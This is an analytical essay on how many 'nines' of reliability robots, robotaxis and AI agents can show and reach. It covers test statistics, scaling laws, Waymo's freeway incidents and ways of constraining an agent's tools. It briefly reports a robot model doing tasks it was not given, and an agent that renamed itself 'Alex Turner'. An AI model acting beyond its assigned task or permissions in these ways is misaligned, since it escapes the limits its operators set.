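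Copies of the same software also share its faults. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same active construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, 2026. Nobody was hurt, but regulators barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways. A thousand cars cover miles a thousand times as fast as one, but if they all misread the same kind of closure, the repeated failures in the fleet's record come from a single fault.

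The effect of changing conditions is harder to quantify. The rule applies only to the mix of items in the test, so six weeks without a failure in spring are little help in predicting how the warehouse robot will handle Christmas stock in new packaging.

Updates make some of the evidence out of date. If the warehouse robot gets new software every ten shifts, no version makes more than 10,000 picks, so even a perfect record can't show that the version in use succeeds more than 99.97% of the time. Ten robots would make 100,000 picks in the same time. A company that updates often therefore needs a large fleet to show that failures are very rare.

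Waymo and Bryan Reimer of MIT disagree about how much evidence from before a software update still applies after it. Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo replies that its recent miles outweigh the old ones, and that safety researchers commonly pool data from different versions, even from different manufacturers. Pooled data is reasonable for judging how much good the service has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about next month's software. After similar freeway incidents in May, Waymo made corrective changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but its cars still drove into construction zones.

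### Simulation and learned models

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator can be wrong about friction or lighting. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running a small number of trials both in simulation and on the real robot. Their estimate of the real success rate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

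The second term, the correction, comes only from the paired trials. For two policies, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by more than 20 to 25%. When the simulator was too far from reality, the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

This method estimates an average, and it would help much less with rare failures. Suppose the robot succeeds in all 300 paired trials, both real and simulated. The correction is then zero, but those trials would probably not have revealed a fault that the simulator misses and that occurs once in 10,000 real picks. Ruling out such a fault would still take about 30,000 paired trials, however many simulations the lab adds.

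Engineers can instead use simulation to test rare and dangerous situations deliberately. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are direct evidence about deadly situations, but only the kinds that human drivers get into. To turn them into a failure rate, engineers would also need to know how often each situation occurs, and the tests leave out situations nobody has thought of.

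Some labs now replace the simulator with a learned world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made certain movements. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models learn mostly from successful attempts. With few examples of failure in its training data, a model might show a robot lifting a cup that it would really have dropped.

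To address this, they alter successful movements, for example by closing the gripper late, and reward the model for video that follows the altered movement and looks physically plausible. They report that the resulting model is useful for judging policies. But researchers chose which errors to include and in what proportions, and there is no real video of the outcomes to check against. Such a model could help a lab discard bad policies early, but it can't yet show that a policy fails only once in 10,000 attempts.

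### Staged release and safety cases

Releasing a system in stages samples rare cases at the rate customers encounter them. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Pan and colleagues would limit early use of AI systems to tasks where a person confirms the result, and would not allow irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field.

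A company can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. After n attempts without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, so the next n attempts should bring no more than about three failures on average. If the next stage has 10n attempts, the limit is about 30 failures, whatever n is. Before each tenfold expansion, the company therefore has to decide whether it could tolerate 30 failures. Releasing in stages limits the damage while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed.

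A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses one to approve new software before release, and later uses crash statistics to check whether the process works. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar document for AI systems in general. It would state the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the test results and the changes that would invalidate those results.

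A safety case can justify more confidence than test miles alone, for instance by showing that a robot's arm is too weak to injure anyone. But it doesn't by itself estimate an average or a tail, so if it depends on a claim that some event is very rare, someone must have counted how often that event happens.

### What a claim of four nines requires

A company that advertises 99.99% reliability should be able to show at least 30,000 attempts by one version of its system, with every intervention counted as a failure. Those attempts should cover many sites and weeks within the stated operating domain. With 3,000 attempts and no failures, it can claim 99.9%. The number of attempts required is also one reason nobody publishes the length of task an AI agent can complete 99% of the time.

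The most convincing record would probably include many failures. Suppose 100 warehouse robots with the same software make three million picks over six weeks and fail 150 times, a rate of one in 20,000. If the failures are independent, the margin of error is about 16%. Even if they cluster as badly as Pony AI's did, the margin is 28%, and the rate is still well below one in 10,000. The company could also see whether most of the failures came from one site or one product, which it couldn't learn from 30,000 picks without a failure.

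## Do more data and larger models make rare failures disappear?

More data and larger models have clearly reduced robot failures, but most of the published gains are within the first two nines, up to 99% reliability. Whether the same methods can remove rarer failures depends on how quickly the failure rate falls with experience. If ten times the experience cuts failures tenfold, a company with a growing fleet can keep adding nines. If a tenfold cut takes thousands of times the experience, even a very large fleet will soon stop making visible progress.

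### A simple model of the tail

Suppose the warehouse robot has many separate causes of failure, and engineers permanently fix each one the first time they see it. If a cause occurs λ times per pick on average, the chance that nobody has seen it after n picks is about e^(−λn).

Suppose also that every tenfold range of frequency contains the same number of causes. As many causes then occur between once in 100 and once in 1,000 picks as between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. This is an even spread over the logarithm of frequency, so the number of causes between λ and λ + dλ is k dλ/λ for some constant k. Each unseen cause adds λ to the failure rate, and the remaining failure rate is

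∫ λ · e^(−λn) · (k/λ) dλ = k ∫ e^(−λn) dλ ≈ k/n

The approximation holds once engineers have found the most common causes. With 23 causes in each tenfold range, k is 10. The robot then fails on 1% of picks after 1,000 picks, 0.1% after 10,000 and 0.01% after 100,000, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many picks.

But the number of repairs stays the same. Engineers find about 23 new causes of failure between 1,000 and 10,000 picks, and another 23 between 10,000 and 100,000. If every repair takes the same effort, each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says. If the main expense is running robots while waiting for failures, each nine costs ten times as much as the last, which is the more pessimistic version reported in The Technium.

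The time it takes to add each nine of reliability depends on how fast the fleet grows. A fleet of constant size that reached 99% in its first year would need nine more years to reach 99.9% and another 90 to reach 99.99%. But if total exposure grows by the same percentage every year, each nine takes the same number of years. Growth of 26% a year gives ten years per nine, as in Brooks's third law. Karpathy's 20 to 30 months per nine at Tesla would require exposure to grow 2.5-fold to fourfold each year. So Brooks and Karpathy could be describing the same tail of rare failures at different rates of growth.

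The earlier example of a hundred causes, each occurring once in 10,000 picks, has an easier tail because each additional nine takes only another 23,000 picks. A tail is harder if rarer frequency ranges contain more causes. If each range has 10^b times as many causes as the range ten times more common, with b between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives a failure rate that falls as n^−(1−b). When b is 0.5, each additional nine takes 100 times the exposure and ten times as many repairs.

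### The cost of a nine under a power law

If a robot's failure rate falls as data^(−a), as in Generalist's formula, each additional nine of reliability (a tenfold drop in the failure rate) requires 10^(1/a) times as much data. In the model of the tail, a is 1 − b.

| Exponent a | Data needed for each nine | Drop in failures when data doubles | Repairs needed, compared with the previous nine |
|---|---|---|---|
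| 1 | 10 times as much | 50% | The same number |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 29% | 10 times as many |
| 0.3 | About 2,150 times | 19% | About 215 times as many |

The last column assumes that engineers fix causes of failure one at a time, which advocates of scale hope to avoid. A learned model may need several examples of a problem before it can handle it, or it may handle a problem that never appeared in its training data.

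If the model needs m examples of each cause, the remaining failure rate is km/n instead of k/n. Physical Intelligence's coffee robot needed 30 to 50 corrections for a single fault. At that rate, a robot would fail 30 to 50 times as often as one whose engineers fixed every fault the first time it appeared, which is a gap of about one and a half nines. But if general knowledge lets a model handle 90% of the causes it has never encountered, its failure rate falls tenfold, a gain of one nine, at every level of exposure.

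Neither effect changes the slope, because each additional nine of reliability still takes ten times as much exposure. Levine's example of a model that understands a slippery-floor sign is therefore good evidence that general knowledge gives a model a head start. For later nines to take less than ten times the exposure, the model would have to handle a growing share of new causes of failure as it learned.

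### Exponents from robot learning

The most useful measurements come from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The researchers used hand-held grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, then ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different training environments and objects. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same place made little difference. A policy trained in 32 environments, each with a different object and 50 demonstrations, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places.

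Their curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of environments and objects. If the score was about 0.9 with 32 pairs, the exponent is roughly 0.64, and a score of 0.999 would take about 44,000 pairs. These estimates are only a rough guide to reliability, because the score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

The result also suggests measuring exposure more by how many different situations a robot encounters than by how many attempts it makes. A robot that packs the same products in one warehouse for a year makes many picks but probably learns little about other warehouses. If so, companies that deploy early to collect data would do better with ten robots at each of ten sites than with a hundred at one.

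Precision can cost even more data than an extra nine. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) trained policies on three simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks, and found that the failure rate fell as a power law in the amount of data. For a fixed success rate, the amount of data N depended on the allowed error P:

log N = m/(P − c) + s

Here m, c and s are constants fitted to the results. As P approaches c, the data needed grows without limit. If the precision term multiplies the data needed by 100, halving the margin P − c raises that factor to 10,000. This supports Brooks and Goldberg's view that contact makes robotics hard, but the paper compared success rates of only 50%, 70% and 90%, so it provides little evidence about rates of 99% and above.

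*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computing, and did so faster than in language tasks. But the review finds no universal exponents, partly because real-robot studies run too few trials to estimate them precisely. Suppose a robot fails 16 of 50 trials, then 5 of 50 after training on ten times the data. The estimated exponent is 0.5, but the 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Cutting the failure rate tenfold might therefore take anywhere from 13 times to several billion times as much data.

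### Prediction error and failure

Many studies avoid this problem by measuring how well a model predicts the next movement in recorded data. This requires no robot trials and gives much smoother curves, but *Physical AI* finds no dependable link between prediction error and success when the robot acts on its own. The 2024 imitation-learning team also found that prediction error often did not track real-world performance, and had people score the robots instead.

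Even for prediction error, the exponent may not stay constant. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested world models, which predict what a robot's movements will lead to. The researchers fitted several curves to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then used them to predict the error of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. The best was

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the amount of computing and the other letters are constants. Its exponent changes with C, and its predictions were two to three times as accurate as those of a curve with a constant exponent. Anyone who extrapolates a robot's failure rate across three nines with one exponent is making a much bolder assumption.

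The constant E is the error that remains however much computing power the researchers add. A robot's failure rate could have a floor too. If its cameras can't detect clean glass, for example, more training of the same kind may never teach it to avoid every glass door. A floor of 0.1% would cap its success rate at 99.9%, even if its failure rate had followed a power law until it neared that floor.

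A model may stop improving with more data because it is too small. Generalist found that models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as it added data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. A company would have to vary both the amount of data and the size of the model to tell whether performance has reached a real limit or the model is too small.

Driving companies have far more operating experience than robot labs, but crash records alone aren't enough to estimate the exponent relating failure rate to the amount of data. Waymo changed its software, its sensors and the cities it operates in as its mileage grew, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from data. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla has the same problem.

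### GEN-1 and its unbroken runs

Generalist's average success rate rose from 64% to 99% with GEN-1, which the company released in April 2026 and adapted to each chosen task with about an hour of robot data. That is a gain of almost 1.6 nines in five months, much faster than Karpathy's pace at Tesla.

More data can't explain most of the drop in the failure rate from 36% to 1%. The training set less than doubled, to about 500,000 hours. With an exponent of 0.5, that would have lowered the failure rate only to about 26%. Generalist's other changes included learning from the robot's own experience and new techniques for running the model. So although GEN-1 is good evidence that robots can improve quickly, it is only weak evidence about the effect of data alone.

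An earlier comparison better isolates the effect of the training data. When Generalist trained the older GEN-0 on these tasks, average success was 19% without its large dataset and 64% with it. Failures fell from 81% to 36%, a gain of about 0.35 of a nine.

GEN-1's unbroken runs say more about its reliability than the rounded 99%. The table applies the zero-failure bound from the previous section.

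| Run without intervention | Lowest success rate compatible with the run | Chance that a 99% reliable robot would manage it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 blocks packed | 99.8% | 1 in 72 million |
| 200 boxes folded | 98.5% | 13% |
| 100 phones packed | 97.0% | 37% |
| 86 T-shirts folded | 96.6% | 42% |

The bound assumes that Generalist fixed the length of each run in advance, but a company might instead publish its best session. This matters a lot for the shirts, since a 99% reliable robot would fold 86 in a row in nearly half of its sessions. It matters less for the blocks, since a robot that packed 99.5% of them successfully would have only about a 1% chance of packing 1,800 in a row even once in a hundred sessions.

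GEN-1 is probably close to 99.9% reliable at packing blocks, but the other runs don't establish even 99% reliability. The runs also count interventions, so a badly folded shirt that nobody stopped to fix might not have ended a run. Generalist says that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%, and that some jobs need more than that.

Generalist's next model, described in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), lets a robot attempt a task after seeing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small adjustments to the model based on five minutes of data, it reached 83%. That is still below one nine (90%), but starting a new task now takes much less data and training.

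Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, was cautiously optimistic about the result but warned that it depends on how far the new task is from the training data (Li, 2026, *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*). Opening an unfamiliar jar may not be very different from the training data if that data shows people opening thousands of other jars.

### How π∗0.6 learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a reliability problem in robots that only copy people. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any in its training data. It is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, which takes it further from that data. More demonstrations by skilled people may not help much, because skilled people rarely get into those situations.

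The company's answer is a training method called RECAP, which uses people's corrections and the robot's own successes and failures:

1. The team trains a second network, the value function, on recorded attempts. At each moment it estimates how many steps remain until the task is finished.
2. The team uses the change in that estimate to judge each action. It can then trace a failure back to an earlier action, such as the bad grip on the coffee filter holder.
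3. Each action gets a yes-or-no label for whether it helped, as the accompanying technical paper describes. The main model trains on good and bad actions alike, with the label as one of its inputs.
4. The team adapts the model to one task with demonstrations, then lets the robot practice. A person takes over after some mistakes and shows it how to recover. On other attempts the robot continues alone, and the team records whether it succeeds.
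5. The team trains both networks again with the new data. When the robot goes to work, the software always gives it the "good" label, so it favors the kinds of action that helped before.

The last step can make the robot perform better than the average of its training data. That data includes many bad grasps, but the robot has learned which ones were bad.

The company tested RECAP on espresso, laundry and box assembly, and reports success rates above 90%. *π∗₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) reports that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Halving the failure rate adds about 0.3 of a nine, so a robot would need about ten halvings to get from 90% to 99.99% success. In one factory, the robot assembled 59 boxes without interruption, which supports a success rate of at least 95% by the zero-failure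 bound.

It isn't clear that the halvings would continue. In 1,000 practice attempts, a robot that is 90% reliable fails about 100 times, which gives it plenty to learn from, but one that is 99.9% reliable fails about once. Learning from failure therefore has the same 1/exposure problem as fixing faults by hand, unless the value function can identify bad actions in attempts that still succeed. RECAP evaluates every action, so it may learn something from near misses, but nobody has yet shown how much.

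The company's later π0.7 does all these jobs with one general model, but matching the specialists' success rates doesn't add any nines.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar homes

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, ran the largest recent test in homes. In September 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Helix 2.5 model (Adcock, 2026). Figure had already trained the model on Index, a large collection of recordings of people's everyday behavior. In the test, the robot picked up toys, folded towels and made beds.

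The test was strict. According to 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the data for each task. For each task, it used the same version of the policy in every home. The robot got no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Evaluators didn't know which policy they were testing, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

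| Task | Without the human-behavior data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure rounds the overall result without Index to 9% in its text. Both policies trained on the same examples of the three chores from other places, so the robot had learned to make a bed from examples. It was then tested in a home it had never entered, with bedding it had never handled.

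Success rose almost sevenfold as failures fell from 92% to 44% of trials, a gain of 0.32 of a nine. That is about the same gain as RECAP's and the one GEN-0 got from its large dataset, though a sevenfold rise in success sounds far more impressive than RECAP's halving of failures. At these low success rates, progress looks slower when counted in nines than in percentages. An owner would still certainly notice the difference between a robot that makes the bed one time in nine and one that does it two times in three.

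A robot's success rate on a long task can be much lower than its success rate at each step. If failures are independent, the robot must handle each toy successfully about 94% of the time to collect all 14 toys 40% of the time. By the same calculation, it folds each towel successfully about 89% of the time. GEN-1's run of 86 shirts supports a success rate of at least 96.6% per shirt, and its block packing supports at least 99.8% per block. The robots and tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder homes are. A gap in this direction is still expected, since Generalist adapted GEN-1 to each task, while Figure's robot had to cope with furniture it had never seen.

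Helix 2.5 reduced the need to collect data in every home. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the model matched an older Figure policy trained at the test site, while using half as much data to adapt to the task. This matters because a company can't send trainers to every customer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of dexterity, for a similar reason.

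Figure also trained four models on amounts of Index data that varied up to eightfold. It used the smaller models to predict the largest one's error, and missed by only 0.54% of the total improvement. But that error was in predicting the next movement. Figure could make a much stronger case by running all four models through the 30 homes and reporting how often each failed.

### New failures and causes nobody has seen

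A learned model can also fail in ways that a simpler machine would not. Generalist taught GEN-1.5 to put a single block in a bowl, but the model sometimes sorted several blocks by color instead. In other trials it helpfully removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, and sometimes put the paper back afterward. Discussing GEN-1, Generalist acknowledged that such behavior can be "at times a liability." It says GEN-1.5 improvises more often, especially on tasks it has had little training on. A warehouse that wants its robot to recover from a dropped parcel may not want it to start tasks it wasn't given, such as reorganizing the shelves.

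Repairs can also create new faults. If each repair introduces q new causes of failure on average, removing N causes takes N/(1 − q) repairs. At q = 0.5 the number of repairs doubles, and at q = 1 the repairs never end. Engineers who patch a separate piece of code can often limit the damage. But retraining one large network may change its behavior anywhere, so a company would have to retest the robot in situations it used to handle and count the new failures.

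Other failures have causes that didn't exist when the company collected its data, such as a new kind of packaging. If engineers fix each cause the first time it appears, it produces exactly one failure, so in the long run the failure rate equals the rate at which new causes arrive. With one new cause a week and 5,000 picks a week, a single warehouse robot can't succeed on more than 99.98% of picks. A hundred robots that share every fix could reach 99.9998%, because each new cause would produce only one failure across all of them.

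This is probably the best argument for a large fleet, and it doesn't depend on any improvement in the models. It works well for a change that affects every site, such as a delivery company's new envelope, but much less well for homes, where each new customer brings different furniture, pets and habits. If the number of new causes of failure grows in proportion to the number of homes, adding homes won't lower the failure rate unless the model can apply what it learned in one home to others.

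### The curve that would settle it

Most published scaling curves don't cover deployment. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they show how a policy improves with more training data, more varied training or more computation during an attempt. They don't directly show how a robot that keeps learning from its work performs on a new task.

A company could measure the missing curve by training the same model on one-hundredth, one-tenth and all of its data, with the number of different sites reduced in proportion. It would test each version on the same job, count every intervention as a failure, and plot failures against data on logarithmic axes. With about 100 failures at each of two data sizes ten times apart, the margin of error on the exponent would be around 0.12. Collecting 100 failures takes about 10,000 attempts for a version that is 99% reliable and a million for one that is 99.99%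 reliable. A lab with one robot couldn't manage a million attempts, but a hundred warehouse robots would make that many picks in ten shifts.

The company should draw a separate curve for sites that contributed no data. If the failure rate there kept falling with an exponent near 1 from 99% through 99.99% reliability, a fleet that grew tenfold every few years could cut its failure rate tenfold each time, and scale would be a realistic route to dependable robots. With an exponent near 0.3, each tenfold cut would require about 2,150 times as much data, so companies would need better methods or easier surroundings. If failures leveled off at new sites but kept falling at familiar ones, that would suggest the robots were learning the particular sites more than the job itself.

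Engineers can also get an earlier warning from the failure log by estimating how often the robot will fail from causes nobody has seen yet. To calculate this Good–Turing estimate, they leave the software unchanged for n attempts, record the cause of every failure, and divide the number of causes seen exactly once by n. Suppose 100,000 picks produce 50 failures, and 20 of them have causes that appear only once. Fixing every known cause would still leave a failure rate of about 0.02%, so the robot would fall just short of four nines.

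## How far can the environment be arranged to suit the machine?

Engineers can also remove a cause of failure from the robot's surroundings. If the warehouse robot can't grip shiny packaging, the warehouse can send shiny boxes to a person, so nobody has to teach the robot to handle them.

How much this helps depends on how concentrated the failures are. Suppose a robot fails on a share f of its work, and its owner takes away a share x of that work, which causes a share y of the failures. On the remaining work, the robot fails at a rate of

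f(1 − y) / (1 − x)

If 5% of products cause 90% of failures, removing them cuts the failure rate 9.5-fold, which adds almost one more nine of reliability. If failures are spread evenly across products, removing some of them doesn't change the rate. The owner also has to recognize the difficult products before the robot reaches for them.

### Floridi's dishwasher

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, calls arranging the environment to suit a machine "enveloping". In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work successfully. A humanoid robot would need great skill to wash dishes at a sink, but a dishwasher needs very little because its designers built a waterproof box to suit the few things a simple machine can do.

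Floridi distinguishes the skill a task requires, which he calls difficulty, from the computation it requires, which he calls complexity. Tying a shoelace is difficult but not complex, and chess is the reverse. Machines handle complexity much better than difficulty, so he expects successful AI to come from changing the surroundings until a difficult task becomes a complex one. Amazon, for example, designs whole warehouses around robots that move shelves.

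As machines become more capable, their environment needs less adapting to suit them. In 2019, Floridi doubted that humanoids would iron shirts in people's homes, and expected box-like machines that take in wrinkled clothes and return ironed ones. Physical Intelligence's robots now fold laundry using arms, without a special box, so household robots may already need less adaptation than he expected.

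Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, also warned that people might adjust to their machines because nothing else works. A robot's success rate would not show the extra work this creates for people. If packers have to turn every label toward the robot's camera, for instance, the robot looks more reliable because the packers are doing more work.

### From a fenced cell to a city

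A fenced cell gives the builder the most control, because fixtures hold the parts in known positions and a barrier keeps people out. Agility's Digit robot works in a guarded cell, and by November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a GXO warehouse in Georgia. That total doesn't show how often the robot needed help.

A storage grid extends this control to most of a building. Robots run on rails above stacks of standard bins, and software tracks where each bin is. Ocado's grocery warehouse in Erith, London, handled about 150,000 orders a week this way in 2021. Robots can still collide with each other on a grid kept clear of people and clutter, and Ocado blamed a fire at Erith that July on a collision between three of them.

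A marked or mapped route lets people share the space but limits where the machine goes. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (2024) mentions a building where staff put machine-readable stickers at the doors so that a robot called Moxi could handle them correctly. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed restricting heavy driverless trucks to specified routes. The trucks could use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on the shortest way between a freeway and places such as depots. Floridi thinks an airport shuttle could plausibly drive itself, but not his village's school bus, which has to cope with snow and patchy satellite coverage.

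An operating domain leaves even more of the environment uncontrolled, because it only states the conditions in which a system may work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists limits on place, time of day, surroundings and traffic as examples. An early California DMV permit allowed Waymo to operate in parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, and in rain and light fog. Within those limits, the cars still had to deal with whatever people did on the street.

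Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, or 13 according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Both say it offered freeway rides in only five. Waymo didn't rebuild these cities' streets. It chose where and when to drive and mapped those places, and this got it much further than Floridi's argument might suggest.

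### Widening the domain

A wider domain adds new work to the old. If a share x of the total is new, and the machine fails on it at a rate g, the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − x)f + xg

Suppose a service is 99.99% reliable, and a tenth of its work moves to a setting where it is only 99% reliable. Its overall reliability falls to about 99.9%, even though it works as well as before in the old setting.

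Waymo has widened its domain in several ways. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company was adding that coverage across five areas within a week in October 2026. A year earlier, Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was working on snow. In 2026, Waymo had trouble with freeways and floods.

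| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Cars passed ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| April 20 | An empty car drove into flood water on a 40 mph road | Waymo excluded more roads and weather conditions |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into active freeway construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and changed the software |
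| November 5 | Three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 | California barred driverless Waymos from freeways |
| November 6 | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | The state cited this incident as well |

Waymo described the first 13 freeway entries in a recall filing with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In the Bay Area, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo changed the software and began resuming freeway operations on June 25. The November closure showed that the change had not removed the problem. California's ban took effect on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while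 it evaluated its performance, though its cars could still use city streets.

A company can define a domain that excludes construction. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a freeway system for slow traffic in fair weather on roads that are "not under construction." But the car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain and then reach a safe state, as guidance from the University of York explains. If it can't recognize a construction zone, a rule against entering one won't help. Maps can show planned closures, and Waymo's remedy included better ways to identify them in advance, but a map won't show a traffic break that police started two minutes ago.

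Waymo's response to the April flood shows how quickly a company can narrow the domain its cars operate in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed, but didn't stop. That same day, Waymo used maps and weather controls to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high, though it had not yet developed a final fix. But this approach depends on how well the company can predict where the water will be. Anderson (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that another Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta in May and got stranded.

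Testing before a launch won't find most of these problems. The California DMV requires companies, except those with heavy trucks, to test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. By the rule of three, even 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than about once in 17,000 miles. In the data Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers had one reported crash per 526,000 miles. The requirement ensures that a company has driven in the new conditions, but it provides little evidence about rare failures there.

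### Who pays for the changes

Brooks does not let anyone at his company, Robust.AI, say that a customer "can just" do something to help the robot. Outsiders have suggested rubber floors, chargers under the floor, radio beacons, QR codes on every pillar, and separate floors for robots and forklifts. These changes would make the robots easier to deploy, but they bring the delay and expense Brooks warns against, and the customer might have to stop work during installation.

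The cost matters most to small customers. If a customer buys n robots that cost C each and save s each per year, and changing the site costs F, the payback time in years is

C/s + F/(ns)

Suppose each robot costs $90,000 and saves $60,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 18 months. Site changes costing $600,000 would add two years to that payback period for a customer with five robots, but only about five weeks for one with 100. This is probably part of why Amazon can design a warehouse around robots, while a company trying out a handful of Carters would rather not change its floor.

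Brooks advises looking for infrastructure that people have already installed for themselves, which adds nothing to the price of the robot. Hospitals once had to add Wi-Fi before they could use robots, but now their staff and visitors expect it. Warehouses already had Wi-Fi for handheld barcode scanners, and floors without trash or large bumps for workers pushing carts. Driverless cars benefit from satellite navigation and digital maps made for human drivers.

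### What factories give their humanoids to do

Factories have mostly given humanoids narrow jobs, although the robots are supposed to fit into places built for people. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from Aitu that separate pieces of fabric and lay them flat for sewing. The robots load and unload sewing machines and presses, so conventional machines still do much of the precise work. Aitu reports a 97% success rate, only about one and a half nines, with one product category and one type of fabric, but estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months.

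PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer. By the rule of three, that run supports a success rate of at least 99.87% under the same conditions, if the company didn't pick its best shift. This is good evidence that a modern robot can repeat a narrow job reliably. A structured environment isn't enough on its own, however. Xiaomi's humanoid also had a single station and a repetitive task, but its success rate was 90.2%.

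At BMW, Hexagon's Aeon carries spoilers about 100 feet from one production line to another. The robot has wheels instead of legs, which avoids some of the difficulty of walking. In Koetsier's *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026), the interviewer points out that a robot doing one job in one place is basically ordinary automation. Hexagon's president, Arnaud Robert, agrees that a large fleet needs robots that can move between jobs as demand changes. A narrow job makes the robot more reliable but gives the factory less reason to buy a humanoid.

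Few humanoids have reached factories. Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's count of more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots in car factories do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task.

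### Arranging software for an agent

Developers can envelop a language-model agent by limiting the tools it can use. A company can give a customer-service agent one tool that issues refunds, instead of letting it write any database command. The tool accepts only an existing order number and an amount no larger than the customer paid. Programmers call such inputs typed because the software checks the form of each one before acting on it.

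OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates the difference between teaching a model and constraining it. Training brought a model to 93% on a test of following complicated data formats. OpenAI then had the software block any token that would break the format, and the score rose to 100%. But a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. For example, both email addresses in Karpathy's payment bug would have passed a check for valid addresses.

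A fixed workflow takes some decisions away from the model. In the earlier example of ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time, having ordinary code do seven of them without error would raise the overall success rate from 90% to 97%. Limiting an agent's permissions prevents particular failures. For example, the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" could not have done so without permission to change its account name. An agent can also try an action in a test environment, a separate copy of the software, before doing anything that affects real customers.

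*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the interface matters by giving GPT-4 Turbo 300 real software bugs to fix. The agent fixed 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with tools designed for a language model. One of these tools was an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors. Without that check, the agent fixed 15%. The agent did worse with a search tool that showed results one at a time (12%) than with no special search tool (15.7%).

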